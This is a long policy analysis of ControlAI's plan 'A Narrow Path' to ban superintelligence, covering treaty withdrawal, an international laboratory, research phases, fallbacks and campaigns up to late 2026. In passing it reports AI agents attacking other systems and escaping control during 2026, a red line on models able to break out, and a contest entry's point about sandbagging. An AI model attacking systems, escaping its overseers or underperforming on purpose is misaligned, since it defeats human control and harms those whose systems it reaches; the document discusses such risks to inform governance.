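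Six months' notice would also give less warning for AI than for nuclear weapons. The draft limits AI systems and requires members to report their chips, but it doesn't limit how many chips they own. A government could legally build an enormous data centre, use it for permitted work, and then give notice. With 100,000 H100 chips running at full speed, it could complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times ControlAI's licensing threshold, in about four months. At more realistic efficiency, the run might take ten months. The rest of the world would have perhaps a year of warning, whereas nearly four years passed between North Korea's withdrawal and its first nuclear test. Miotti's later proposal to limit the computing power of each data centre would lengthen the warning considerably.

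Better drafting could fix some of the problems. A suspended withdrawal notice could lapse, so that a state that later decided to leave had to start again. A member under investigation could remain bound by the treaty until inspectors finished. Restrictions on chip exports could begin on the day a member gave notice, while it still needed the chips. In 2009 the Security Council affirmed that a state remains responsible for breaches of the Non-Proliferation Treaty committed before leaving, and an AI treaty could include that principle from the start. But governments are more willing to sign agreements they can leave. If leaving were too hard, the United States and China might never join, which would be worse than a treaty with a weak withdrawal clause.

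The Non-Proliferation Treaty survived North Korea's withdrawal, and no other member left over the next two decades. Japan and South Korea, which had the most to fear, relied on American protection and didn't build bombs. One withdrawal therefore need not end an AI agreement, at least if the departing country has few chips. But the remaining members would still need some reason to feel safe without resuming their own development, and it's hard to think of an equivalent of the American nuclear guarantee. The nearest may be a promise by all the others to cut off the departing country's supplies and, as a last resort, to attack its data centres. The United States considered bombing North Korea's reactor in 1994 and decided against it, partly because of the war that might have followed.

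### If GUARD or another institution fails

The idea of a single international laboratory goes back to Miotti's and Bilge's earlier work. In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil proposed that only a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) should develop models above 10^24 FLOP. Bilge's treaty blueprint reserved models between 10^23 and 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP for a Joint AI Safety Laboratory and banned larger ones. A commenter on the plan's summary thought GUARD was a variant of the same idea, a Manhattan Project for AI with more attention to international stability and a ban on competitors.

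If any one laboratory could cause a global catastrophe, concentrating dangerous research in a single laboratory reduces the number of places where one could start, an advantage people may overlook when they call it a single point of failure. Five laboratories that each had an independent 1% chance of a disastrous accident in a given year would have a combined chance of about 4.9%, compared with 1% for a single laboratory with the same standards. The single laboratory would also have no competitor pressuring it to hurry.

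The case is different for capture, theft and incompetence. A spy would have to break into only one organisation to get the world's most advanced models. A host government could seize the building and the chips, and the other members might have to accept it or fight. If GUARD's scientists settled on a mistaken approach to controlling AI, no rival team would have the resources to show that they were wrong. This last problem could do the most damage to Phase 2, which depends on good research.

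The agency in the 2023 treaty would have had another conflict of interest. It would have verified members' compliance, researched highly powerful AI itself, adjusted the thresholds, and lifted the ban if it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. Its researchers would presumably have wanted to continue their work, and the same organisation would have judged whether they could. *A Narrow Path* improves on this by dividing these jobs between a commission, a tribunal and a laboratory, provided that the commission's staff know enough to contradict the laboratory and don't expect their next jobs there.

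Scholefield and colleagues are stricter and propose no exemption for an international research institute. Their treaty would subject every developer above the threshold to audits by a network of national AI safety institutes, and states would have to pause any project whose risks the institutes found unacceptable. Under a similar rule, staff from several countries, none of them employed by GUARD, could inspect it. GUARD could also spread its work over a few secure sites in different countries and let members jointly shut any of them down. A host country would then gain less by seizing its site, but spies would have more sites to target.

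The treaty's institutions would also need funding. International organisations depend on contributions from governments, which gives large contributors leverage. The United States provided 22% of the budget of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, until 2011, when it stopped paying after UNESCO admitted Palestine as a member. UNESCO survived by cutting programmes and staff. An AI inspectorate that suddenly lost a fifth of its budget might have to stop inspecting some data centres, and the country that had stopped paying could be the one that most needed inspection.

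A commenter on Miotti and colleagues' summary suggested that GUARD could raise money as companies do, by selling shares and subscriptions to its models. The commenter thought this would win industry's support, make GUARD more productive and shorten the dangerous period of the arms race. It would also make it harder for one government to cut off GUARD's funding. But shareholders would want growth, and GUARD could grow fastest by releasing more capable models. The plan is meant to remove that pressure. Members could instead pay several years' contributions in advance into a fund that no single government could withdraw from. If a large member left, GUARD would then have enough time to find other money or shut down its models safely.

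### How far governments had moved by October 2026

A treaty between the United States and China looked unlikely in 2025. *The Global Risk in Trump's AI Action Plan* (2025), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, says the plan emphasised deregulation and called for countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies. China called for greater cooperation in response, but the article interprets this as further evidence that both governments saw AI as a national competition.

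The two governments have since started to talk about the subject directly. Axios reported in September 2026 that, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (*U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). The United States said both sides had agreed to the term. The Chinese statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune (*China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*), although Beijing also said it valued Washington's use of the other term. The next exchange is due by November.

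The incident channel resembles the hotline in the 2023 draft treaty, which is probably the part of that treaty that requires the least of governments. The channel might have helped in July if the systems that OpenAI's agents attacked had been Chinese. Neither side has agreed to limit training, allow inspections or report its chips. A disagreement over the name matters more than it would in most negotiations, because a treaty against superintelligence requires both governments to accept that superintelligence is the problem.

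Trump has given little sign that he wants such a treaty. Four days after the announcement, he promised never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*. The previous weekend, the article reports, he had said that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". On the day he promised not to stifle AI, he and six technology companies signed a voluntary, non-binding accord on internal controls and outside auditors.

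Still, Scholefield and colleagues expected that governments might act only after people had seen concrete harm, and the dialogue came two months after the attack on Hugging Face. They report that some researchers consider a two-country treaty more feasible in the short term than one with many members, and that others would begin with non-binding agreements and shared norms. The dialogue fits both descriptions. Realistically, each government could next tell the other how it would stop a dangerous training run on its own territory, as Miotti's draft would have required, and then rehearse it. That would involve no inspections and reveal few secrets, and each side would learn whether the other could stop its own companies.

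## Which phases have a fallback and which depend on the one before

In Phase 2 of *A Narrow Path*, if governments had agreed to stop building superintelligence and kept their word, researchers would use the time to learn how to build powerful AI that people can control. Legislators can work to a deadline if they care enough, but nobody can promise a scientific discovery by a certain year.

### What Phase 2 has to achieve

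Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that intelligence is just the ability to accomplish goals, and that people can learn to measure it. Developers already have scaling laws, which are observed patterns linking a model's performance to the computing power and data used to train it. They can use these laws to predict that a bigger model will be better, but not how big it must be to write software as well as a professional or become good at persuading people. Miotti wants a theory that can predict this.

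He would begin by having governments and economists run experiments that build on the comparison with remote workers and record exactly where the AI fails. Many benchmarks only compare AI models with each other, and developers sometimes train their models on the test questions. The experiments could tell a minister whether a model can do 80% or 90% of a salesperson's job, which is more useful for planning than knowing that it is two points ahead of a rival.

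Engineers also need a precise way to state what an AI must never do. In some fields, programmers write a formal specification, a mathematical statement of how a program must behave, and then prove that the program meets it in every case, not just the ones they tested. Miotti gave military helicopter and nuclear software as examples. Such proofs take a lot of work. The seL4 kernel, a program that controls a computer's hardware, has fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and proving that it met its specification took about 20 person-years. A large language model contains billions of numbers that nobody chose, and nobody knows how to write "don't help anyone make a weapon" as a mathematical statement.

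Miotti would start with more limited proofs. Engineers could verify the most important components, or show that a system is safe under certain assumptions, such as a fixed amount of computing power and no internet connection. He cited work on specifications for AI at ARIA, the British government's agency for ambitious research. He would also get help from narrow AI systems such as AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's program for proving theorems.

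This last idea may conflict with the red line on AIs that improve AIs. AlphaProof is a found system. If a similar program helped engineers redesign a language model so that they could prove things about the model, a regulator might conclude that the program had played a major role in improving an AI. The rule could exempt safety research, but companies would then have a reason to label much of their work as safety research.

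The intended product is something like a more powerful AlphaFold that covers most of chemistry and biology. It wouldn't act against people on its own, but someone could use it to design a pathogen, so misuse would remain a problem even if Phase 2 succeeded completely. Miotti would therefore have GUARD, the plan's international laboratory, release only research it had shown to be safe, and sometimes only to member governments. He also expects arguments over who gets the wealth and which jobs people should refuse to hand over to machines, and he doesn't claim to have the answers.

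### If the science fails

Miotti's interviewer doubted that theory had to come first, since people built steam engines by trial and error and the theory followed. Miotti replied that people could learn from an exploding factory because it doesn't end human history, while superintelligence might leave nobody to learn. He added that the makers of the first atomic bomb had a theory of nuclear physics, so they could at least calculate whether it would ignite the atmosphere.

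This is a good argument for waiting until there is a theory, but it doesn't show that researchers will find one. If they don't, Miotti wants the ban to continue. This is a fallback because people would give up the larger benefits of Phase 2 and make do with the AI tools the law already allowed. It is also the only fallback that covers a whole phase.

If scientists don't develop a better measure of intelligence, the ban could still gradually fail. Regulators would have to keep relying on computing power and comparisons with workers, and compute limits restrict less every year as training methods improve. David Wood's suggestion of switching to a pause on all new AI would help, because regulators wouldn't need to know how intelligent each system was.

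It would be worse if researchers settled on a theory that seemed to work but was wrong. Miotti mentioned nuclear tests with much larger blasts than their designers expected. In the best-known case, the Castle Bravo test of 1954, American designers predicted about 6 megatons and got about 15, because they hadn't realised that one form of lithium would add to the explosion. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Those designers understood nuclear physics far better than anyone now understands intelligence. Bridge builders know how big a safety margin to leave partly because bridges have collapsed. The margin that Miotti wants below the level of superintelligence might not cover a mistake like the one at Castle Bravo.

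### What each phase needs from the others

Several Phase 0 measures would work in one country alone, including bans on dangerous capabilities, licenses for developers, mandatory safety cases and tests of models against remote workers. If that country were the United States, the rules would cover most of the leading AI companies. An emergency shutdown would also work in one country, as long as every copy of the model runs on computers there.

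Other measures depend on cooperation from other countries. A limit on the size of data centres achieves little if a company can build a bigger one across the border. Controls inside chips require the cooperation of at least the countries that dominate the supply chain. A guarantee that nobody anywhere will build superintelligence requires a treaty. Miotti said in the interview that national restrictions would erode without a stable one, because a government that had restrained its own companies would watch others rush ahead and wonder, "Why am I limiting myself?"

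Phase 1 also depends on Phase 0 because the international commission would check that each member had a working licensing regime and enforced the safety conditions. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors similarly check the records that each state must keep of its own nuclear material. Without licensing records, AI inspectors would have to find every large group of chips themselves.

GUARD also depends on national rules, because Miotti wants it to do more advanced research than the law would let private companies do. If one regulator let its companies exceed those limits, they could overtake GUARD, and the other members would gain little from belonging to it.

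Phase 2 needs the time a ban provides and GUARD as a secure place to build the most powerful systems and share the results. Much of the science can be done without either. Miotti said that governments should start work on the comparisons with human workers now, through their existing AI safety institutes, and that researchers can develop specifications without waiting for a general theory. Only the last step, building transformative AI, has to wait for a stable international system, although the summary by Miotti and colleagues puts the science after that system.

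If the treaty collapsed in year six, funding the science from the beginning would at least have given developers six years of results to use, whereas following the phases strictly in order might have left them with almost none. Early funding costs little compared with the other measures and helps whatever happens politically.

### Whether a later phase can repair an earlier one

Phase 1 could repair some failures of Phase 0. If a regulator became too friendly with a local company, the international commission might notice, and so might other countries, since Miotti wants members to monitor each other. Sanctions could then push the government to fix its regulator. This would probably work if the government was careless or short of money, but not if it was powerful and had decided to protect the company.

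GUARD's benefits could also persuade holdouts to sign the Phase 0 treaty, though they would come late. *Local detours on a narrow path*, a write-up of the contest entry on Chinese politics, recommends offering rewards and threatening penalties from the start. The rewards include access to markets and advanced chips, important roles in GUARD, and exclusive use of the best models that have passed safety tests. GUARD can't hand out models before it has built any, but governments could promise each member a share when they sign. According to the write-up, China has more to lose by breaking a treaty now than it will once it can make enough of the most advanced chips itself.

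Phase 2 could fix the weakest part of Phase 0, its reliance on computing power, by giving regulators a direct measure of intelligence. This would be the most valuable of the fixes and probably the slowest to arrive, which is one reason to start on it immediately. Another is that the comparison with remote workers is an early version of this measure.

But research could also damage the earlier phases. A theory good enough to predict what an AI will be able to do would probably help someone build a more capable one with fewer chips. The interviewer raised a similar worry about GUARD, whose discoveries could serve good and bad purposes. Miotti proposed strict security and controlled release, which might hold back a finished model for years. But an idea would be harder to keep secret when scientists from many countries had worked on it.

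All these repairs, such as a better regulator or a more accurate measure, would come too late if someone had already built superintelligence.

### The responses to each failure

The table draws on the plan's summary, ControlAI's later briefs, Miotti's interview and reviewers' accounts of the plan. "None found" means none of these describes a response, though ControlAI may still have considered one.

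| Measure | How it could fail | Stated response | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | A government repeals it | International cooperation to make repeal less likely, but nothing for afterwards | None found |
| No AIs improving AIs | A company breaks the rule | Loss of licences, deletion of the system, prosecution | Enforcement measure |
| No breakouts | A model turns out to be able to escape | Remove or constrain the ability, or withdraw the model | Enforcement measure |
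| Safety cases | A developer can't produce one | Ban on developing or deploying the system | Enforcement measure |
| Compute thresholds | A very capable model stays below them | Treat a model that outperforms remote workers as over the threshold | Fallback |
| Emergency shutdown | The developer doesn't act | The computing provider shuts the model down | Fallback |
| National regulator | Industry captures it, politicians overrule it, or nobody creates it | None in Phase 0; international monitoring in Phase 1 | None found |
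| Treaty | A member cheats | Sanctions | Enforcement measure |
| Treaty | A major power never joins | Shared benefits as an incentive, but nothing if that doesn't work | None found |
| GUARD, commission and tribunal | One collapses or a member takes it over | None | None found |
| Science of intelligence | Researchers can't learn to control superintelligence | The ban continues | Fallback |

Most of the stated responses deal with companies, while most of the gaps concern governments. This is serious because governments have to carry out nearly all the responses. A company that hides a training run faces a regulator with strong powers, but if the regulator stops working, those powers are lost, and so is the test against remote workers. The first two fallbacks in the table therefore can't be relied on when the national regulator has failed.

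### What one fallback would be worth

If each phase had a 70% chance of success once the phase before it had succeeded, the chance that all three would succeed would be about 34% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). If governments also prepared a fallback for Phase 1 that worked in half the cases where the international system would otherwise fail, Phase 1's chance of success would rise to 85% and the overall chance to about 42% (0.7 × 0.85 × 0.7). Equally good fallbacks in all three phases would raise the overall chance to about 61%.

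These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones. Multiplying them is valid only because each 70% assumes the earlier phase succeeded. The result also depends on what counts as success. Without any fallback, there is about a 15% chance that the first two phases succeed and only the science fails, which leaves people under a ban that still works. If that counts as safe, the chance of a good outcome is 49% without the Phase 1 fallback and about 60% with it.

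A fallback helps more when the phase it covers is more likely to fail. If Phase 1 had only a 40% chance of success and the other phases kept their 70%, the overall chance would be about 20%. A fallback that worked in half the cases where Phase 1 failed would raise it to 34%. A treaty between rival powers looks like the hardest part of the plan, so preparing a fallback for it would probably help most.

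Arms control is an example of what such a fallback might look like. *Local detours on a narrow path* mentions the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the United States left when missile defence became more important to it. The treaty had only two sides, so it ended when the United States withdrew in June 2002. The next day Russia abandoned START II, an agreement to cut nuclear warheads that had never taken effect. But the older START I treaty, with its inspections, remained in force until 2009, and three weeks before the withdrawal the two presidents had signed a looser treaty that also limited warheads. The two countries therefore still had limits after losing two agreements.

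A treaty on AI could have similar layers. If an agreement to ban superintelligence broke down, the incident channel and a separate agreement to report large training runs could continue, provided that governments had written them not to depend on the ban. They would offer less protection than a working ban, but they could still give governments warning and a reason to keep talking, and rebuilding from there would be easier than starting from nothing.

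### What the Apart Research sprint found

In June 2025, Apart Research and ControlAI invited people to attack the plan in a short research contest. Gideon Daniel Giftson T's entry criticised the lack of planning for black-swan events, which are rare shocks that few people expect. According to Longterm Wiki, he went through all six Phase 0 policies. Its summary gives no examples of such shocks, but a war over Taiwan is an obvious candidate. A war could slow AI development by cutting off the supply of advanced chips, and make cheating easier by stopping inspections between hostile countries.

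Nobody can write a separate plan for every rare event, so it makes sense to prepare things that would be useful in many of them, such as money in reserve, rehearsed shutdowns and a rule about who takes over if an institution can't meet. Given the gaps in the table, the criticism seems fair, at least for failures of governments and international bodies.

Giftson T's main remedy was a moratorium on general AI until the tools for analysing it catch up. The plan would let regulators license a general model that stayed within the red lines, whereas his proposal would halt general AI development until part of the Phase 2 science succeeded. This would protect the world better if the licensing regime turned out to be weak, but at a much higher economic cost. He thought his recommendations would put the world on track to tackle superintelligence if someone built it anyway, but the summary of the entry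 gives little reason to expect that.

The reviewer called the entry thoughtful and mentioned its points about sandbagging and treaty incentives, but not the one about rare shocks. The entry on China, from the same sprint, also examined Phase 0 and recommended better incentives. Its author received feedback from Tolga Bilge and Dave Kasten, who co-wrote the plan. ControlAI invited the criticism, which reflects well on it.

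The findings of a sprint like this don't deserve much weight. The organisers asked entrants to find weaknesses, so it isn't surprising that they did, and Giftson T's entry is dated one day after the sprint began. Apart Research uses sprints partly to find promising researchers. *How Apart Research would use marginal funding*, an appeal to donors, describes a funnel with "a wide entry and a narrow exit", in which many participants stop after the first stage.

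Of the individual arguments, the complaint about incentives is the most convincing, because two entrants reached it through different reasoning and the reviewer agreed with one of them. The blogger who reviewed the plan in its first week supports the complaint about vague definitions. Both entries concentrated on Phase 0, so the sprint provides much less evidence about the international institutions and the science, where a failure might be harder to repair.

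### Whether a plan should publish its fallbacks

ControlAI may have had good reasons to leave some fallbacks out, one being that no acceptable second option exists. Miotti came close to arguing this when he told the Future of Life Institute that most of the paths open to humanity end badly, including those where countries try to cooperate and fail. He sees war as the only alternative to cooperation.

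The Machine Intelligence Research Institute defends its draft treaty in a similar way. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* lists serious drawbacks, including the loss of America's lead in AI, the risk that inspections will leak secrets, and losses for industry and financial markets, but argues that racing to superintelligence would be worse.

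This argument is strong against people who would rather race, but it doesn't justify leaving out fallbacks, because a treaty can fail without an all-out race following. The American withdrawal in 2002, for example, ended a treaty while other limits survived. If a ban loses one member or a regulator loses its budget, superintelligence is still a long way off and there is time to do something else, so the argument that nothing can be done applies only to the last stage of failure.

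The other reason is that a published fallback can weaken the ban. Opponents could cite it as proof that even the ban's supporters expected failure, and governments might negotiate less seriously if they knew an easier option was waiting. Neither the summary nor the interview contains this argument, so others could make it in ControlAI's defence, but Miotti has not.

The worry is reasonable. In 2012 a small group of European and International Monetary Fund officials prepared for Greece to leave the euro. They worked in secret because depositors who heard about it might have emptied the Greek banks and caused the exit the officials were trying to avoid. Greece stayed in the euro. Governments could prepare for the collapse of an AI treaty in the same way. A campaign group can't do this for them, but it could publicly ask them to do it and leave the details to them.

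The harm from publishing a fallback depends on who would like it. If the fallback were a joint laboratory in which allied countries raced to build superintelligence, officials who already wanted to race would have a reason to let the treaty fail. If the remaining members planned instead to keep the ban and stop selling chips to any country that left, a government thinking of leaving would see mainly a disadvantage. This kind of fallback strengthens the original agreement, but only if other governments know about it.

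The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a published procedure to use if the deal failed. Any country in the deal could accuse Iran of a serious breach and bring back the old United Nations sanctions within 30 days, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto their return. Iran still went far beyond the deal's limits after the United States left it in 2018. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025, and the sanctions returned, although Russia and China refused to recognise them. The response was late and flawed, but the three governments had a procedure to use because the negotiators had written it down ten years earlier.

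## ControlAI's later proposals for the case where the major powers do not act

*A Narrow Path* offers a reluctant major power a share of the benefits of safe AI, but has no further step if that power still refuses to sign. ControlAI has since worked on this problem through its Direct Institutional Plan of 2025, under which it tries to win governments over one at a time. ControlAI and Conjecture, the AI company where Miotti used to work, have also proposed that smaller countries band together and put pressure on the United States and China.

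### The Direct Institutional Plan

The Direct Institutional Plan has two steps. The first is to design policies against superintelligence and the technologies that could lead to it. The second is to inform everyone relevant in a democracy, including legislators, ministers, civil servants and journalists, and convince them to take a position on those policies. ControlAI did much of the first step when it wrote A Narrow Path and its policy briefs, so supporters can start with the second. They don't have to join ControlAI, which encourages them to approach politicians in their own countries.

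The briefs propose almost the same licences and prohibitions everywhere, but ControlAI adapts its argument to the reader. For Britain, it points out that a Labour minister had said the party would make AI companies' voluntary safety commitments mandatory. For the United States, it writes that specialised AI can protect American "warfighters" while superintelligence threatens national security. It also presents its application licence as a way to accommodate members of Congress who want to regulate AI one sector at a time.

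ControlAI prefers this approach because legislatures and governments already have the power to stop superintelligence, so going to them openly is the most direct route. It thinks politicians respond to clear and honest explanations, and that its British pilot campaign proved this without complicated political manoeuvring. It also argues that each country that acts makes a worldwide restriction more likely, because the early countries can build pressure for a treaty.

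ControlAI adds that nobody had genuinely tried this before, which is too strong. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, the policy writer Anton Leicht describes AI safety groups pressing for regulation in the European Union, Britain and elsewhere. ControlAI was probably unusual in asking so many individual politicians to sign a warning about superintelligence.

The plan seems to assume that the main political obstacle is a lack of information. That is partly right, since many legislators had probably never heard a careful argument about extinction from AI. But some will understand the argument and still decide that their country can't risk stopping while others continue. For those legislators, the two steps include only more persuasion.

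The Direct Institutional Plan is therefore mostly a way to start Phase 0. It is a fallback only in the sense that countries don't have to wait for each other. If the American Congress refuses to act, Britain can still pass its own ban. But the countries that would give up the least by banning superintelligence are those where nobody is close to building it, and their bans would do little to stop an American or Chinese laboratory. If lobbying failed in the countries that matter most, the campaign would have no other method.

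### What the campaign had achieved by December 2026

Britain has the longest record. In less than three months, the pilot campaign persuaded more than 20 members of its parliaments to support ControlAI publicly, over a third of those it had briefed. The total passed 100 by December 2025, according to Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI*. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* records 125 supporters on 5 May 2026, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. At the end of July, Ahmed (2026) still gave the figure as "more than 125" in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*

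This is a lot for a small organisation that relied almost entirely on contacting strangers, but it is far from a majority. The Westminster supporters are split almost evenly between the two houses, so about 46 sit in the House of Commons, or 7% of its 650 members. Growth had slowed by the summer.

The signatures also don't necessarily show support for a ban. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* warned that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, but asked the government only to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who is leading the campaign for ControlAI, told Ahmed that success for her would include serious investment in Britain's own AI capabilities as well as guardrails on superintelligence. These goals are compatible, but a government could easily make the investment and postpone the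 guardrails.

On 8 September 2026 the campaign moved on to an actual ban, when the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drafted. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the bill would create criminal offences punishable by large fines or prison, monitor and restrict the precursors of superintelligence, and require the government to seek a global ban.

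Unlike ControlAI's earlier briefs, the bill also defines superintelligence as AI that could seriously damage British security because it can neutralise, circumvent or subvert the human authorities responsible for it. Regulators could apply this definition without a measure of general intelligence, which nobody has, but they would need to show that a system could defeat the authorities before it did so, and there may be no safe way to test that. Much would therefore depend on how well the rules on precursors worked.

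Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, an article for the radio station LBC, reported that more than 70 parliamentarians had called on Prime Minister Andy Burnham to adopt the bill. Their call came three days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone. ControlAI's briefings were not the only cause, since Coxon's resignation and the summer's escaped agents had alarmed many people. But ControlAI already had a finished bill and a list of sympathetic politicians. This may be the best argument for the Direct Institutional Plan, because governments often act after a shock and tend to use whatever proposals are ready.

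The bill is still unlikely to become law. Pinsent Masons notes that bills from individual members very rarely pass, because they get little parliamentary time and usually lack government support. In December 2025 the government held that existing rules were sufficient. Burnham has since appointed an AI minister who attends cabinet. Berger welcomed the appointment, but it doesn't commit the government to a ban.

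ControlAI advised on a smaller proposal, a 2026 amendment that would let the government order British data centres to shut down as a last resort during an AI emergency. More than ten MPs supported it. The amendment would address one weakness of A Narrow Path. The 2024 plan depended heavily on developers and computing providers being willing to switch off their own systems. The government wouldn't lose revenue by ordering a shutdown, as those companies would, but its order wouldn't apply to a copy of the model running abroad.

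Miotti says ControlAI has shared a draft bill with US congressional offices in both parties. The most prominent bill so far is from Sanders and Casar, and it isn't clear that ControlAI had any part in it. Sanders credited scientists with developing it, according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*. The bill resembles ControlAI's proposals in some ways. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House version would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, the same figure as ControlAI's, and that the head of a new department would adjust the threshold every year. The bill would also make it American policy to prevent superintelligence worldwide through international agreements, work with allies and export controls.

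The House and Senate versions were both still in committee when The Standard reported on them in November. The day before the Senate version appeared, President Trump had told the United Nations that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme to control AI".

The congressional elections in November improved the odds of a ban somewhat. Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Wiblin in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, a podcast transcript from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Most laws need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes 67 there and 290 in the House. Even if every Democrat voted for a ban, it would need four Republican senators to pass. If Trump vetoed it, an override would need 11 Republican senators and 40 Republican representatives.

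Wiblin expects narrower measures to do better, such as stronger controls on chip exports to China, and perhaps whistleblower protections, compulsory incident reports and kill switches. ControlAI would probably welcome most of these. They would make a later ban easier to enforce, but companies could comply with all of them and still build superintelligence.

The campaign is newer elsewhere. In Canada, MPs and senators from several parties have signed a statement asking their government to negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime against superintelligence, according to AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI*. The German version of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* had one named supporter in April 2026. It called for protecting Germans but then read "Canada should negotiate" the agreement, so someone had evidently copied the Canadian statement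 and missed a word. The mistake is minor, but it suggests that a small team is stretched thin when it campaigns in many countries.

### A coalition without the United States or China

The Canadian campaign asks a country with no prospect of winning the AI race to help stop it. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, a late 2025 paper that Leicht attributes to ControlAI and Conjecture, had already described how a group of such countries might do this. The online summary names Gabriel Alfour and Eva B as its authors, and Alex Amadori answered objections to the paper on behalf of the group behind it.

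The argument starts from an earlier paper by the same group, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*. Once AI can do most of the work of AI research, the country with the best AI also improves it fastest, so its lead can only grow. Eventually it could dominate every other country. Middle powers can't win such a race and can't individually persuade a superpower to stop. Their remaining option is the "Vassal's Wager", in which a country allies with a superpower and hopes that the winner will respect its independence. This also fails if the superpower loses control of its AI. Alfour and colleagues conclude that most middle powers would be better off if nobody built superintelligence, and should act together to prevent it.

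The proposed agreement would have two parts. The first would check that countries obey the ban, using something like the verification articles in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty. The second, which is the proposal's own contribution, would press other countries to accept those checks.

The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of both the world's economic output and its population. Until then, no member would have to impose a penalty, so the first countries to sign wouldn't face an angry superpower alone. Each government could also see that others were serious before it took any risk.

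The population requirement is hard to meet. The European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada, South Korea and Australia together produce roughly 30% of world output but have less than 10% of the world's people. Adding India would fill the gap. Without India, the coalition would need several other very large countries, such as Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil. These governments have less experience of AI policy and would have to believe that superintelligence was a greater danger than a trade dispute with Washington or Beijing.

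When the agreement took effect, members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to countries outside it and restrict imports of AI services from them. As an outside country's AI research became more dangerous, members would move from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then to broad embargoes, and finally to complete economic isolation.

Members would agree on the red lines and the penalties beforehand and impose the penalties together. The target would know what to expect and couldn't direct all its retaliation at one member. This is better than the 2024 plan, which didn't specify its sanctions. It also partly avoids the problem of the Security Council veto, because members wouldn't need the Council's permission to stop trading.

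Alfour and colleagues hope the coalition would grow until a superpower found it worthwhile to join. Each superpower could badly damage its rival by taking the coalition's side, so neither would want the other to join first.

Unlike the 2024 plan, they also address what happens if economic pressure fails. A superpower that believed superintelligence was close might accept enormous temporary losses for a chance of total victory, and Alfour and colleagues acknowledge that complete isolation might not stop it. Members would therefore declare beforehand that extremely dangerous AI research amounts to an imminent armed attack, which would allow them to claim a right of self-defence. In practice, this would presumably mean attacking or sabotaging data centres.

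Other governments might not accept the claim of self-defence. When Israel made that claim after bombing an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. The larger problem is that the likely targets have nuclear weapons, and Miotti himself had said that forcing a nuclear power is tricky. Amadori thinks that economic measures could slow the superpowers down and give middle powers time to strengthen their militaries, and that military deterrence would then have a good chance of working. That seems optimistic, at least for the next few years. A coalition that included Britain and France would have some nuclear weapons, but neither government seems likely to risk a nuclear war over a data centre. The proposal includes no further measures if the threat of force also fails.

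### Whether the coalition could enforce a ban

The obvious objection is that the coalition would leave out the United States and China. American companies design most advanced AI chips and train most of the leading models, and China has most of the rest, so a ban without them would mainly bind countries with little advanced AI to give up.

Leicht goes further and thinks the strategy can't work. He calls the paper admirably honest about how much pressure a ban would take, and thinks its account shows why the strategy would fail. Governments with very different politics would have to commit completely, with no way to back out gradually and large rewards for whoever defected first. He also expects the strategy to backfire. If it became well known, Americans would see a movement trying to regulate their companies without their consent, and middle powers would see one asking them to sacrifice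 their own interests.

Middle powers would have clear incentives to defect from the coalition. The research organisation Forethought advises them to do nearly the opposite of what ControlAI proposes: help the United States beat China, and use its need for their help as leverage to protect their own position. It has in mind countries such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which are among those the coalition would need most. An American president could offer any of them early access to powerful AI in return for staying out, and the offer would become more valuable as the coalition became more threatening.

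Someone asked Amadori about a version of this problem, in which the United States presses members one at a time. He admitted that the first version of the proposal hadn't dealt with it. He suggested very heavy penalties for members that leave, but thought the main protection was leaders who sincerely believed superintelligence would be a disaster for their countries. Heavy exit penalties would also make hesitant countries less likely to sign, so he is probably right that conviction matters more. ControlAI's lobbying could help to create that conviction, so the Direct Institutional Plan is a precondition for the coalition as well as an alternative to it.

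The main reply to the objection is that a coalition could control parts of the supply chain that the superpowers can't replace quickly. MIRI's technical governance team similarly argues that its own treaty could be effective without worldwide membership if a coalition controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. The Netherlands has ASML, Taiwan has TSMC, and South Korean firms make much of the specialised memory that AI chips use. Chatham House, a London think tank, advises middle powers to gain influence by becoming indispensable in one part of the supply chain. Even Leicht accepts that these countries have "real leverage", though he thinks using it would be economic suicide.

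MIRI's reply only partly supports the middle-power proposal, because MIRI envisions a coalition led by the United States and China. The smaller countries with the most leverage tend to depend on American protection. Taiwan relies on American weapons to defend against a Chinese invasion, and it would take an extraordinary threat for its government to cut off chip supplies to the United States.

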